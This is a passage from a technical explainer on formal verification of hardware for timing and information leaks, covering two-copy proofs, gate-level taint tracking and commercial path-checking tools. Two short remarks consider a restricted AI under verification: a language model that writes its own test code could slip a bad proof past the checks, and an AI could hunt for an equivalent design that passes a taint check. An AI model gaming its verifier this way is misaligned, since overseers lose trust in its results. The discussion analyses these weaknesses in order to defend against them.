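4. If the last byte of the secret points to the guessed line, the request has to wait for the earlier write, and the program gets control back a few cycles later than usual.

An attacker can learn one byte in at most 256 guesses, much as the timing of "done" reveals one digit of the PIN. The second change allowed a Meltdown-style leak, in which a cancelled illegal access still alters the cache. Both modified designs passed all the functional tests supplied for the processor. UPEC produced a P-alert for each design in about a minute. It produced L-alerts in 3 minutes for the Orc design and 18 minutes for the Meltdown-style one.

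The original RocketChip had neither leak, but UPEC found a different fault in it. Software could change the start address of a locked memory range without a reboot, which violates the processor's specification. Proving the original design free of covert channels took 35 minutes when the secret was outside the cache. When the secret was inside, the solver returned 20 P-alerts, and working through them took ten person-days.

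Later versions automate more of this. In *MCU-Wide Timing Side Channels and Their Detection*, Müller, Duque Antón and colleagues (2023) look for leaks between programs that take turns on a microcontroller. They start with the set of all registers and memory except those in the processor core and the victim program's own memory. They assume that everything in the set matches across the two copies in one cycle, then use a solver to check whether it still matches in the next. If a mismatch appears somewhere the attacker can read later, the chip is vulnerable. If it appears only in a temporary buffer, they remove that buffer from the set and check again. When no mismatch remains, the set is a relational invariant, so the two-cycle check covers attacks that may last thousands of cycles.

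Comparing two copies of Pulpissimo, an open-source microcontroller, exposed an attack nobody had described before. An attacker's program can use an accelerator and a memory device to record a victim program's memory accesses, then read the record. Müller and colleagues repaired the design and proved the repaired version secure against this class of attack.

### False alarms

Arbitrary starting states include states that the chip can never reach. Suppose the PIN lock's three-bit counter can represent the values 0 to 7, but only 0 to 4 ever occur. If the RTL raises "done" at the first wrong digit when the counter is 6, the solver can start both copies there and report a leak. To rule out this false leak, the engineer has to prove that the counter never exceeds 4 and add that invariant to the assumptions.

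For a processor, these invariants can take a lot of work. UPEC avoids many of them because both copies start in the same state, so most impossible behaviour is identical in both and produces no difference. Fadiheh and colleagues dealt with the rest through a few general constraints: no access to protected memory is under way at the start, the cache follows its communication protocol and returns the same non-secret data to both copies, and the operating system never loads the secret on an attacker's behalf.

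These constraints hold if the cache and operating system are correct, which other people have to establish separately. If a bug makes the cache violate its protocol, the proof does not rule out leaks that depend on that bug.

### Telling the solver that the halves are identical

SecIC3 (January 2026) modifies the IC3 algorithm to make use of the two copies. Its first technique uses their symmetry: when the algorithm shows that a group of states is unreachable, swapping A and B gives a second unreachable group, so it can exclude both at once. The second adds a bit for each pair of matching registers and sets it to 1 when they differ. Excluding the states where this bit is 1 proves the two registers equal in one step, however wide they are.

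Tan and colleagues tested this on ten open-source designs, including arithmetic units, a cache, a secure enclave and two processors. They checked whether secret data could affect each design's timing, allowing only inputs for which the design should take constant time. They compared SecIC3 with unmodified versions of two IC3 tools, ABC-PDR and rIC3, with a one-hour limit for each proof. SecIC3 proved eight designs between 2.0 and 49.3 times faster than the better baseline, and 16.5 times faster on average. These speedups use the fastest setting for each design, and no single setting was best for all of them.

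A floating-point multiplier and divider still timed out. For the multiplier, SecIC3 could guarantee only the first 15 cycles, and the baseline only the first 14. The two copies of the multiplier have 512 register bits in total, compared with 9,026 for the two copies of the Rocket processor. The Rocket proof took only seconds, so size alone is a poor guide to how hard a proof will be.

In June 2026 Dai and colleagues added equalities with conditions such as "if the transaction is active" and reran all ten designs with a 30-minute limit. SecIC3 again failed to prove the divider within the limit, but rIC3 now proved it in 34 seconds and ABC-PDR in 80. The multiplier remained unsolved, and they suspect that the arithmetic itself is the obstacle.

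### Letting a language model split the proof

*SLED-IFV* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, September 2026) leaves the solver unchanged and uses a language model to find an easier way to present the proof. The model receives the RTL, the secret, the observed output and the assumptions, and it can propose two kinds of help.

The first is a list of public control registers that should always hold equal values in the two copies. The solver must then prove the original assertion together with these equalities on the unmodified pair.

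The second is a simple law that replaces a difficult module. Cryptographic hardware often "masks" a secret by splitting it into random shares, so that no single wire carries it. Two copies of a masked multiplier may hold quite different shares of the same number, and the arithmetic on shares can be too hard for the solver. The proof may need only that the recombined output is the product of the recombined inputs. The model writes this law, and the solver proves it for the real module. The solver then proves the original assertion with the module replaced by a stand-in that may output anything the law allows. Since the stand-in can produce every output the real module can, the proof also holds for the real design.

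Dai and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 as the language model and plain ABC-PDR as the baseline:

| Design | Help proposed | Plain solver | With the split proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked multiplier | law | 39.3 s | 0.84 s |
| Floating-point divider | law | 281 s | 7.1 s |
| Masked adder | law | 1,224 s | 2.0 s |
| Masked step of the Keccak hash | law | 1,459 s | 59 s |
| PicoRV32 processor | equalities | 212 s | 57.7 s |
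| Ibex processor | equalities | none in 12 hours | 55.8 s |
| HMAC/SHA logic, first property | equalities | 502 s | 21.7 s |
| HMAC/SHA logic, second property | equalities | 8,020 s | 26.0 s |
| Small masked cipher | both | none in 12 hours | 13.8 s |

The masked adder has the largest speedup, 603 times. The running times exclude the language model, which took about 25 seconds per attempt and needed one to four attempts per design. For the small cipher, neither kind of help alone was enough within 12 hours.

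A wrong proposal usually only makes the proof fail, and the model then tries again after being given the reason. In one experiment, six of nine first proposals passed, and all nine passed after this feedback. A separate control program rejects any proposal that alters the original assertion or adds assumptions. To show that the test setup doesn't accept everything, the solver must also refute a law known to be false and find the leak in a design built to leak.

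This is close to the arrangement described earlier for a restricted AI, but one weakness is that the language model also writes the code that tests each law and the false law that checks this code. These tests catch honest mistakes, but they would be weaker evidence if the model were trying to get a bad proof accepted, so the control program's own checks would then matter much more. The equalities are safer from this problem because the solver proves them on the real design.

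### How large a design can be proved

The largest designs with proofs of this kind are versions of BOOM. *A Scalable Formal Verification Methodology for Data-Oblivious Hardware* (2023), by the group behind UPEC, proves that basic arithmetic instructions on BOOM take the same time whatever their data. One copy of BOOM has more than 500,000 bits of state, and the group reduced the two-copy model to about 47,000 by simplifying parts such as the caches. The solver then needed about five seconds for the proof, but people first had to find invariants that excluded false alarms.

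*H-Houdini* (2025) describes an algorithm that learns the relational invariants mostly automatically, by splitting one huge check into many small ones that run in parallel. The property to prove was that programs built only from an approved list of instructions do not reveal register contents through timing. Learning the invariants took under ten seconds for RocketChip and 7 to 199 minutes for the different versions of BOOM.

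Dong and colleagues proved the same property for the largest version, MegaBOOM, in about 15 minutes on 11 processor cores, where the earlier method had needed over three hours on 160. Without their technique, the model checker found no proof even for the small version in 24 hours. The technique replaces a complicated module in both copies of the circuit with a single bit that records whether the two modules have received identical inputs so far. As long as the inputs have matched, the modules' outputs must be equal. Otherwise, the outputs may be anything. The model checker can then ignore how the module works internally. A person chooses which modules to replace, and some replacements need a small proof of their own.

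Properties that cover speculation, where a processor runs instructions before it knows whether they are needed, are harder to prove. Dong and colleagues added a protection to BOOM that delays all speculatively loaded data, and proved it for MegaBOOM in just under three hours. They designed the protection so that the proof would not have to establish that the processor finishes instructions in the right order, which is difficult. The protection made programs 28% slower on average.

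A more selective protection had an overhead of 22.7%, and its proof could not be completed on any standard version of BOOM. The proof succeeded only on a cut-down processor that tracks four unfinished instructions at a time, where it took 12.5 hours and relied on several unproved assumptions.

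## Gate-level information flow tracking

Engineers can also look for leaks with a single copy of the design by giving every signal an extra bit called a taint bit. A taint bit of 1 means the source may have influenced the signal. They set the source's taint bits to 1 and add logic that computes the taint bits of all other signals in every clock cycle. If taint can never reach the sink, the design satisfies noninterference.

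*Complete Information Flow Tracking from the Gates Up* (Tiwari, Wassel and colleagues, 2009) introduced gate-level information flow tracking (GLIFT), which works on individual gates. Tiwari and colleagues tracked untrusted data, but the same logic works for secrets because only the choice of source and sink changes. For the PIN lock, the source is the stored PIN and the sink is "done".

### Taint through an AND gate

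Take an AND gate with inputs a and b and output o, and call their taint bits a_t, b_t and o_t. Earlier tracking systems used a crude rule for every operation, which taints the output if any input is tainted:

```
o_t = a_t | b_t
```

Here | means "or" and & means "and". The crude rule never misses a flow, but it often flags flows that don't exist. For example, if a is 0 and untainted, the AND gate's output is 0 whatever b is, so a tainted b has no effect.

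To find the exact rule, take each combination of values and taints, change the tainted inputs in every possible way, and check whether the output can change. This gives the following values of o_t:

| a and b | Neither tainted | Only b tainted | Only a tainted | Both tainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

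The top right entry is the least obvious. Changing one of the two zeros leaves the output at 0, but changing both makes it 1, so the output is tainted. The whole table reduces to one line:

```
o_t = (a_t & b_t) | (a_t & b) | (a & b_t)
```

The crude rule taints the output in 12 of the 16 cases and the exact rule in 8. Tiwari and colleagues show why the difference matters with a one-bit counter that flips every cycle unless a reset signal sets it to 0. Each value of the counter depends on the previous one, so under the crude rule, once the counter is tainted, it stays tainted. Under the exact rule, an untainted reset clears the taint, because it sets the counter to 0 regardless of the previous value.

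The other gates have similar rules. For an OR gate, an untainted 1 blocks taint from the other input. A NOT gate passes taint on unchanged, and an XOR gate taints its output whenever either input is tainted. To track a whole circuit, engineers add the matching taint logic to every gate, wire it in the same pattern as the gates, and pair every register with a second one that stores its taint. A program can do this automatically.

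In the fixed-time PIN lock, "ok" comes from an AND gate whose inputs are "done" and a bit that stays 1 until a digit is wrong. The second input is tainted because it depends on the stored PIN. In cycles 1 to 3, "done" is an untainted 0, so "ok" stays untainted. In cycle 4, "done" is 1 and "ok" becomes tainted, which is correct because the lock now reveals whether the guess was right. The crude rule would taint "ok" in all four cycles.

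### Branches and timing

Suppose a program contains the line "if secret then j := 1", and j starts at 0. When the secret is 0, the assignment never runs, so a tool that follows data from one assignment to the next finds no flow. But anyone who reads a 0 from j learns that the secret is 0. This is called an implicit flow.

Gates have no equivalent of a line of code that doesn't run. As Hu and colleagues explain in their survey, synthesis turns a condition into a multiplexer, a small circuit that outputs one of two data inputs depending on a third input, the select signal. Here the multiplexer chooses between 1 and the old value of j, and the secret is the select signal. The ordinary taint rules cover the secret because it is an input like any other.

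Taint bits also cover timing, because the taint logic computes a new one for every signal in every cycle. In the early-exit PIN lock, if the first digit is right, "done" stays at 0 in cycle 1, but its taint bit is 1 because a different stored PIN would have made "done" rise.

Like other checks on a digital design, taint tracking misses leaks through power consumption. Tiwari and colleagues exclude these leaks from their analysis, along with radio emissions, physical tampering and untrusted components.

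On an ordinary processor, tracking this thoroughly soon taints everything. Tiwari and colleagues give a three-line example, in which X is tainted:

```
1:  if X == 0, jump to line 3
2:  R1 := 1
3:  R2 := 1
```

R1 depends on X. R2 receives a 1 either way, but the cycle in which it arrives depends on X, so information flows from X to R2 too. In the hardware, X controls which address goes into the program counter, the register that holds the address of the current instruction. The program counter becomes tainted, and it stays tainted because each address is computed from the one before. The program counter also determines which instruction the processor fetches, and therefore which register the processor writes. Soon all the registers are tainted, and perhaps all of memory.

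### A processor designed for tracking

Tiwari and colleagues responded by designing a processor on which this cannot happen. It is a simple 32-bit machine that takes five cycles per instruction, and they built it on a reprogrammable chip. Its instruction set lacks three common features:

- **Conditional jumps.** Both branches of an "if" always run. Each instruction carries a condition bit that decides whether the processor stores the new result or writes the old value back. If the condition is tainted, so is the destination register, whichever value it receives. The program counter stays clean.
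- **Loops of variable length.** A special jump instruction repeats a loop a fixed number of times, which the programmer writes into the program.
- **Computed memory addresses.** Writing to a tainted address would taint all of memory, because the write could have gone anywhere. Programs can use only fixed addresses, or addresses at a fixed distance from a loop counter.

Because the fixed loops are bounded, they also avoid a theoretical obstacle. Dorothy and Peter Denning showed in 1977 that no procedure can find every information flow in arbitrary programs, because it would also have to determine whether any given program halts.

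The tracking logic made the processor 70% larger and lowered its top clock speed only slightly, from 131 to 129 MHz. The restrictions on programs often cost much more. Tiwari and colleagues wrote five small programs by hand for the new processor and compared them with C versions compiled for Nios, a commercial processor of similar size:

| Program | Instructions executed on Nios | Instructions executed on the GLIFT processor |
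|---|---|---|
| RSA encryption | 44,880 | 39,297 |
| MD5 hash | 1,226 | 1,431 |
| Bubble sort | 20,621 | 30,358 |
| Network state machine | 441 | 3,322 |
| AES encryption | 12,807 | 1,082,207 |

AES needed about 84 times as many instructions because it uses secret values to choose entries in a table. The GLIFT processor can't use a secret as an address, so it reads all 256 entries for each lookup and keeps the right one. Tiwari and colleagues describe their machine as "bigger, slower, harder to program, and computationally less powerful" than an ordinary microcontroller. In return, no program can make the processor mark data as trusted if untrusted data influenced it.

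### What a clean sink guarantees

Taint logic is sound, meaning that if the sink is untainted, no information has flowed to it from the source. More precisely, if two runs have the same public inputs but different secrets, every signal whose value differs between them is tainted in both.

1. At the start, only the source differs, and it is tainted.
2. If a gate's output differs, some of its inputs must differ, and those inputs are tainted. Changing tainted inputs can therefore change the output, and that is when the gate's rule taints it.
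3. Registers carry both the value and its taint into the next cycle, where the same argument applies.

If the sink is untainted in one run, it would have had the same value with any other secret. One simulated run of the fixed-time lock with 4219 typed in is enough to show that, for that input, "done" reveals nothing about which of the 10,000 possible PINs is stored. Simulating two copies of the lock would compare only two stored PINs at a time.

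This also turns a property of two runs into an ordinary assertion about one run of the design with its taint logic:

```
!done_t
```

The assertion is stricter than noninterference, because the converse of the guarantee fails. A tainted sink may be a false alarm. Fan and colleagues give a small example with a tainted input c and an untainted input d:

```
a = c & d
b = (not c) & d
y = a & b
```

The output y is always 0, because a requires c to be 1 and b requires it to be 0. But suppose d is 1:

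| Signal | Value if c is 0 | Value if c is 1 | Taint bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| y | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The taint on a and b is correct, since both depend on c. Both inputs to the last AND gate are tainted, so its rule taints y. The rule is exact for a single gate whose inputs can vary independently, but here a and b can never both be 1, and the gate's taint logic doesn't include that constraint.

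Multiplexers built from gates have the same problem. Suppose the select signal is tainted and both data inputs are an untainted 1. The output is 1 whichever input the multiplexer selects, but the taint logic marks it as tainted. Hu, Oberg and colleagues (2011), in *Theoretical Fundamentals of Gate Level Information Flow Tracking*, measured how common such errors are in small circuits. An exact rule would taint the carry output of a 4-bit adder for 79.4% of all combinations of input values and taints, while gate-by-gate tracking taints it for 86.9%.

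They also fixed the multiplexer by adding a redundant AND gate that combines the two data inputs and feeds the final OR gate. The multiplexer computes the same function as before, but when both data inputs are an untainted 1, the new gate also outputs an untainted 1, which keeps the taint from reaching the output. A checker can therefore reject one harmless circuit and accept another that computes the same function. If a restricted AI's harmless design failed the check, the AI could look for an equivalent design that passes, so false alarms might only lead to extra attempts and a somewhat larger circuit.

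### Why nobody tracks exactly

Adding enough redundant gates removes every false alarm of this kind, but the number required can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Exact tracking is hard by any method. Suppose all the inputs to an arbitrary logical formula are secret, and the formula currently evaluates to 0. The exact taint bit for its output is 1 if some other inputs would make the formula 1, and 0 otherwise. Computing that bit therefore means deciding whether the formula can ever be true, which is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. All known methods for such problems take exponential time in the worst case.

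The direct method builds the full table, as for the AND gate. A circuit with n inputs has 2ⁿ combinations of values and 2ⁿ combinations of taints, so the table has 2²ⁿ rows. Hu, Oberg and colleagues needed almost two hours to generate exact taint logic this way for a 4-bit arithmetic unit with ten inputs, but 0.23 seconds to generate taint logic gate by gate. Beyond 12 inputs, the exact method was too slow to use.

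Practical tools therefore accept some false alarms. Designers can reduce the number with more precise taint logic, but that logic is larger and slower to simulate.

### Larger building blocks

One way to improve precision is to write rules for whole operations instead of gates. Ardeshiricham, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Register Transfer Level Information Flow Tracking for Provably Secure Hardware Design*, present RTLIFT, which adds taint logic directly to RTL code. For a multiplexer that outputs a when s is 1 and b when s is 0, the exact rule is:

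```
o_t = (s ? a_t : b_t) | (s_t & (a_t | b_t | (a != b)))
```

The first part passes on the taint of the selected input. The second part lets a tainted select signal taint the output only if the data inputs differ or at least one of them is tainted. This removes the false alarm with two untainted 1s without adding a gate to the design.

RTLIFT has a crude and an exact rule for each operation, and the user can choose between them separately for data and control. An engineer looking only for timing leaks can use crude rules for the arithmetic and exact ones for the conditions, because timing leaks come from the conditions. A netlist doesn't allow this, because its conditions and arithmetic have both become gates. Ardeshiricham and colleagues report that verification ran more than five times as fast as with gate-level tracking.

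CellIFT, which Solt, Gras and Razavi (2022) released as open source, tracks information flow through cells such as adders, multiplexers and comparators. Synthesis programs and simulators already break designs into these cells, so CellIFT can handle any RTL code that those programs accept. It scales to the most complex processors with publicly available designs. CIRCT, an open-source hardware compiler project, now has its own implementation of CellIFT.

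The overhead is still high. Mega-BOOM, the largest version of BOOM, has about 136,000 cells. According to Fan and colleagues, CellIFT increases the design to 5.81 times its original size and makes simulation 143.72 times slower, so a test that took one minute takes about 2.4 hours. Memories account for part of the overhead on complex designs, according to *HybriDIFT*, a later project that tracks them separately.

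Unlike the logic in the GLIFT processor, this taint logic does not have to be part of the finished chip. Engineers usually add it for testing and remove it before manufacture, so it lengthens testing but does not make the chip slower or larger.

### Precision only where the property needs it

CellIFT applies the same exact rules everywhere, but much of that precision is unnecessary. Suppose a processor has a defence that should keep secrets out of its branch predictor, the unit that guesses which way a program will go next. A single taint bit for the whole predictor is enough to check the defence, because the bit stays 0 if the defence works and becomes 1 if it fails, which shows the engineer where to look. The table of unfinished instructions needs finer tracking, because some of its entries legitimately hold secrets while others don't.

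Choosing the precision by hand is impractical. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Compass*, point out that with just three options for each of the roughly 193,000 gates in the Rocket processor, there are 3 to the power of 193,000 combinations. Their tool starts with the crudest option everywhere and adds precision only in response to false alarms:

1. Give each module one taint bit and the crude rule.
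2. Ask a model checker whether taint can reach the sink. If it can't, the proof is finished.
3. If it can, take the run that the model checker found and test whether changing the secret in that run can really change the sink. If it can, the leak is real.
4. If it can't, trace the false taint backwards from the sink to a place where a more precise rule would have stopped it. Improve the rule there and return to step 2.

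Compass finds the place automatically, but a person chooses the new rule from an ordered list of options. A bad choice makes the taint logic larger than necessary but not unsound, because every option catches all real flows. On the processors that Yang and colleagues tested, Compass had a simulation overhead of 205%, compared with 351% for CellIFT.

Fan and colleagues automated the remaining step in a tool called CEGAR-T, published in September 2026. For each false alarm, a solver looks for the smallest set of cells whose rules must become more precise to keep the sink untainted. Those cells then get only the precision needed to remove the alarm. For example, if the alarm involves a three-input AND gate with one tainted input, the new rule blocks taint when the other two inputs are untainted and at least one of them is 0, but stays imprecise for all other patterns of taint.

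They tested CEGAR-T on six open-source cores: Ibex, Rocket and four sizes of BOOM. The property was the same as in the *H-Houdini* proofs, that approved "safe" instructions do not reveal register contents through timing. The averages were:

| Taint logic | Size compared with the original design | Simulation time compared with the original design |
|---|---|---|
| CellIFT, one taint bit per bit | 5.64× | 34.65× |
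| CellIFT, one taint bit per word | 4.99× | 6.16× |
| CEGAR-T | 1.42× | 1.79× |

A word here is a group of bits that the RTL treats as one value, such as a 32-bit register. Much of the speedup comes from tracking words instead of bits (second row), and CEGAR-T also works on words. Tracking whole words can cause false alarms in designs that pack secret and public bits into one word, though Fan and colleagues found none in their tests.

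Using the crude rule everywhere was the slowest option, at 67.17 times the original simulation time. The rule's logic takes little compute, but more than 70% of the time went into checking false alarms. Starting from the crude rule on Mega-BOOM, CEGAR-T improved the rules of only 751 cells, in 19 rounds. On the smallest BOOM, nearly all the improvements were to multiplexers. A processor reads a register through a tree of multiplexers, so under the crude rule one tainted register taints every read, even when the program reads a different register.

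Neither tool removes false alarms like the one in the y = a & b example, where every rule is already exact. Compass alerts the user to such alarms, but none occurred in the experiments. CEGAR-T can recognize one with a solver query that compares the run with those for every other possible secret, but it cannot change the taint logic to prevent the next one. A 2026 Princeton thesis, *Advancing Hardware Information Flow Tracking*, addresses these cases directly. Fan and colleagues say that in their experience most false alarms come from crude rules, so this limitation may not matter much for processors.

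### Simulating taint and proving its absence

With the improved taint logic, Fan and colleagues ran 200,000 random tests of 50 safe instructions on each core. At most two tests per core raised an alarm, and the checks showed that these were all false alarms. In separate tests that included unsafe instructions, the tool found real leaks early on.

These results cover every possible secret, but only for the programs that ran. Dong and colleagues' two-copy proof of the same property for Mega-BOOM covers all programs made of safe instructions.

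To prove the absence of taint, engineers give the design and its taint logic to a model checker, which covers every program as well. A taint bit for every register bit would add as many bits of state as a second copy of the design, so taint tracking saves state only if it is coarser than that. False alarms also matter more in a proof than in simulation, where somebody can check a false alarm and continue with the next test. In a proof, one false alarm in any run the design could produce makes the assertion fail, and the engineer has to improve the taint logic before trying again. Taint logic that CEGAR-T has refined on random tests may still be too crude for a proof, because a model checker also covers runs that random testing is very unlikely to produce.

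Yang and colleagues used Compass for proofs about a harder problem, leaks through instructions that a processor runs speculatively. For Sodor, a simple processor with a two-stage pipeline, the time to a complete proof fell from hours to 5.2 minutes, including the time spent improving the taint logic. They also found two bugs in ProSpeCT, a processor designed to prevent such leaks, and its designers confirmed them.

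For Rocket, which has about three times as much code as Sodor, the model checker did not reach a complete proof. With CellIFT's logic, it ruled out leaks in the first 41 cycles after seven days of computing. With Compass, it ruled out leaks in the first 159 cycles after 25.3 hours, on a model of the processor in which every memory access finds its data in the cache. The Compass result holds for every program and every secret, but only for those 159 cycles.

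## Security path verification and the properties engineers write

Chip companies can buy the source-and-sink check as a product. Engineers usually state the check in terms of a path, asking whether data from source A can ever reach sink B under stated conditions. Jasper, which Cadence later bought, launched an app for this in 2013 called Security Path Verification. According to the announcement, EEJournal's *Jasper Launches Security Path Verification App* (2013), the app would cover requirements that engineers cannot express in standard SystemVerilog Assertions. Noninterference is such a requirement, as the three one-bit circuits showed.

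### A key register and a debug port

Suppose a chip keeps an encryption key in a register called key_reg. The chip also has a debug port, a set of pins through which engineers read internal registers while testing it. A password unlocks the port. While it is locked, nothing about the key should come out of it, except in data that the chip has encrypted with the key. In a simplified notation, the property is:

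```
source       key_reg
sink         debug_out
condition    debug_unlocked == 0 in the cycle when data reaches debug_out
not through  aes_core
```

The engineer marks the source, and the tool attaches a taint to its contents. The tool searches for a run in which the taint reaches the sink while the condition holds. If no such run exists, it reports the sink as unreachable, which is the result the engineer wants. Several details of the query change what a proof means.

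One is the timing of the condition. Suppose someone with the password unlocks the port, then locks it again while a buffer behind it still holds part of the key. One cycle later, the buffer sends its contents out. The property above catches this because the port is locked when the key arrives. But if the engineer had assumed that the port stays locked from the moment the chip starts, the tool would never consider this run and would report a proof.

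The last line excludes a permitted route from the check. Encrypted data depends on the key, so without this line the tool would report every encrypted message as a leak. SemiWiki, a trade site for chip designers, gives a similar example in which a secure register's data may reach the system bus only through the encryption block. But the exclusion permits anything that comes out of aes_core. If that block has a test mode that copies its input straight to its output, the key can leave unencrypted and the path check will not find it, so the encryption block needs separate verification.

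In large designs, engineers often replace big blocks, such as memories, with empty stand-ins ("black boxes") so that the search finishes. They must tell the tool whether taint may pass through each one. If they allow it, the tool can report leaks that the real block would prevent. If they don't, the tool misses any leak through the block, such as when the processor copies the key to memory and the debug port reads it from there.

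When the tool finds a run that violates the property, it shows the run as a waveform, a chart of signals over time, and the engineer follows the taint from the register to the port. The design may have a bug, the run may depend on a situation that can't occur, or the run may use a route the engineer forgot to permit. In the last two cases the engineer changes the property instead of the design, and each change removes some runs from what the proof covers.

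### One check written three ways

Engineers can also build a path check from ordinary formal tools. *Checking Security Path with Formal Verification Tool*, by Dushina, Shah and colleagues, describes how STMicroelectronics and Cadence did this for a television set-top box chip that uses keys to decrypt the video stream. Of the chip's three main internal interfaces, only interface A may read keys back, and only when a block of access rules allows it. The engineers wrote the property for interface C, which must never return a key, in three ways.

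The first way uses a symbol, an arbitrary value that stays constant throughout a run. Constraints prevent this value from entering the chip through any other interface, so it can come only from the key store. The tool then proves that interface C never returns it:

```
assume  interface_a_data != symbol
assume  interface_b_data != symbol
assume  system_memory_data != symbol
cover   keystore_data == symbol
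prove   interface_c_data != symbol
```

The "cover" line requires the tool to show that the symbol can enter from the key store. Without it, the constraints might be so strict that no key ever enters the design, and the proof would succeed only because there was no key to leak.

This works best in a design that only moves data. If the design also computes new values, one of them can happen to equal the symbol and cause a false alarm, which the engineer has to remove by adding another constraint. Dushina and colleagues see some benefit in this, because people learn about the design while working out the constraints.

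The second way is self-composition, which uses two copies of the design with different keys and asserts that interface C returns the same data in both. It needs no constraints of this kind. The third uses X, which represents an unknown bit in hardware languages. The tool injects X at the key store and proves that it never appears at interface C. This takes the least work to set up, but the result depends on how the tool spreads X through the logic. For example, ordinary Verilog simulation treats an unknown "if" condition as false, which can hide an influence.

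The property for interface A needs a precondition. The engineers picked an arbitrary address, assumed that the rules block forbids reading it, and proved that interface A never returns the key stored there. They verified three paths in all. Each proof took 5 to 30 minutes, and the engineers had to replace some blocks with stand-ins to complete the proofs.

### What the vendor discloses

Cadence's product page for the *Jasper SPV App* says the tool can prove "with mathematical certainty" that nobody can illegally read or overwrite secure data, even when the hardware develops a fault. The page calls the method "path sensitization" but doesn't explain it. According to SemiWiki, the tool inserts a unique tag, called the taint, at the source and checks whether it can appear at the destination. *Verifying Security Aspects Of SoC Designs*, Jasper's own account in Semiconductor Engineering, mentions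 an automatic way to abstract the connections through large blocks.

None of these descriptions includes the rules for how the tag spreads through the logic, and those rules determine what a proof means. In the early-exit PIN lock, with the stored PIN as source and "done" as sink, the gate-level rules taint "done", but a rule that follows only copies of the PIN would not. A proof under either set of rules could be summarized as "secure data cannot reach the output", but only a proof under the gate-level rules would rule out the 40-guess attack.

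*HardFails* (Dessouky, Gens and colleagues, 2019), an independent test, reported that industry-standard tools tracked the functional flow of information but did not model its timing. Cadence may have changed its product in the seven years since. To find out, a customer has to test it on a design with a known timing leak.

### Where the list comes from

According to SemiWiki, Jasper's app takes the RTL and a list of undesired paths as inputs. Engineers usually derive such a list from a security assessment, which Dessouky and colleagues describe as part of the development process at chip companies. Once the chip's main features are settled, a team writes down the assets that need protection, the entry points to them, the adversary's capabilities, and the objectives that would stop an attack. Other engineers translate these into properties and tests for particular parts of the design. Dessouky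 and colleagues write that people have to anticipate all the requirements and that the process depends heavily on their expertise.

Jasper's engineers, writing in 2013 on DeepChip, a forum for users of chip design tools, list key storage, random number generators, counters and timers as typical places to protect. For each one they ask whether anybody can read or modify it, and whether a hardware failure could expose it. Hu and colleagues add other types of property. Isolation forbids information from flowing in either direction between two parts of a chip with different levels of trust. Constant time requires that the secret not affect how long an operation takes. Design integrity concerns undocumented flows that somebody deliberately added to the design.

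Checklists like these help people remember the common cases, but the form of the list also affects what happens when somebody forgets an entry. Jasper's app takes a list of forbidden paths, so it never checks a path that nobody thought of. Mentor's rival product, Questa Secure Check, takes a spreadsheet of the secure storage and the paths that may reach it, and checks that no others can. If an engineer forgets a permitted path, the tool reports a violation and somebody corrects the spreadsheet. Both products still miss any secret that the engineer forgets to list.

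### HardFails: 31 bugs in a real chip design

Dessouky and colleagues, whose team included engineers from Intel, tested how much such checks find in practice. They collected 31 RTL bugs in PULPissimo, a system-on-chip, which combines a processor with memory and other devices. Müller and colleagues later found a new attack in the same microcontroller. Dessouky's team had inserted 21 of the bugs, mostly modelled on publicly reported vulnerabilities in real products, and the other ten were already in the design.

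They tried two Jasper tools on the bugs, Security Path Verification and Formal Property Verification, which checks ordinary assertions. They had also organised a public competition, Hack@DAC, in which 54 teams searched two chip designs for bugs over about three months. The PULPissimo round lasted a single eight-hour session. The teams had the chip's security goals and a description of the adversary, but no list of bugs. They mainly read the code and ran simulations.

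Path verification found 6 of the 31 bugs, property verification 15, and the teams 19. Property verification also found all six of the bugs that path verification found. Between them, the formal tools caught seven that the teams missed, the teams caught eleven that both tools missed, and nobody caught the remaining five. Here are some examples:

| Bug | Path verification | Property verification | Competition teams |
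|---|---|---|---|
| Two devices have overlapping address ranges, so an untrusted one can reach the other's registers | found | found | found |
| A reset clears the lock on the chip's input and output pins | found | found | missed |
| The debug password check compares only 31 of 32 bits | missed | found | missed |
| The debug interface has no password | missed | missed | found |
| The design uses an insecure hash function | missed | missed | missed |
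| The AES key sits in unprotected memory | missed | missed | missed |

Several of these bugs would not violate the key register property above, because the key still never reaches a locked port. The property assumes that "debug_unlocked" is 1 only when somebody has entered the right password. If the check ignores one bit of the password, guessing takes half as many attempts. If the password is hard-coded in the design, anybody who reads the RTL can unlock the port. If the check does not reset after a successful login, the next user gets in without a password. PULPissimo contained all three bugs, and path verification found none of them.

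Path verification is meant to find faults like the unprotected AES key. But Dessouky and colleagues point out that the RTL alone doesn't show whether the key is protected. In a commercial chip, the firmware (low-level software stored on the device) copies the key to a location at startup and then sets the access rules for that location, so an engineer looking only at the RTL can't tell which memory addresses to mark as the source.

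Dessouky and colleagues attribute the missed bugs mainly to technical limits of the tools, which they say have trouble with bugs that span many modules, leaks through timing or cache state, and interactions with software. One of their examples comes from Ariane, a second open-source design, which takes a different number of cycles to refuse an illegal memory access than to report that an address is not in use, so a program can work out which addresses are in use. Checking this would have meant analysing at least seven modules together. This part of the study is now dated, because two-copy proofs from the last few years do cover timing and caches, on much larger processors than Ariane.

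Dessouky and colleagues' own figures suggest that the formal tools missed many of the bugs in PULPissimo because the bugs are hard to express as properties, not because the search was too large. Twelve of the 16 bugs that both tools missed were within a single module. Where the paper gives the number of states a tool would have had to consider for one of these bugs, it is at most 16. Property verification also found two bugs in modules with about 10⁹⁶ states. An interface without a password, for example, is consistent with the rest of the RTL, so someone has to know that it should have one. The teams found that bug because people who read a design bring unwritten expectations to it.

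The study is small, and the formal tools' results depend on which properties the researchers chose to write. Dessouky and colleagues consider their results a best case, since commercial chips are more complicated than PULPissimo.

### Listing whom to trust instead of attacks

Engineers can rely less on foresight by writing a single broad property that covers attacks nobody has listed. Mehmedagić and colleagues did this for integrity in 2023 with UPEC for Operation Integrity, a version of the two-copy method.

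A chip may contain blocks bought from other companies, and a vendor may have sabotaged one of them. One example is a DMA engine, a block that copies data between memory and devices so that the processor doesn't have to. RISC-V processors can stop untrusted programs from writing to protected memory, but this protection applies only to the processor, so a sabotaged DMA engine can write to the same memory directly. To prevent this, designers add access control to the connections between blocks.

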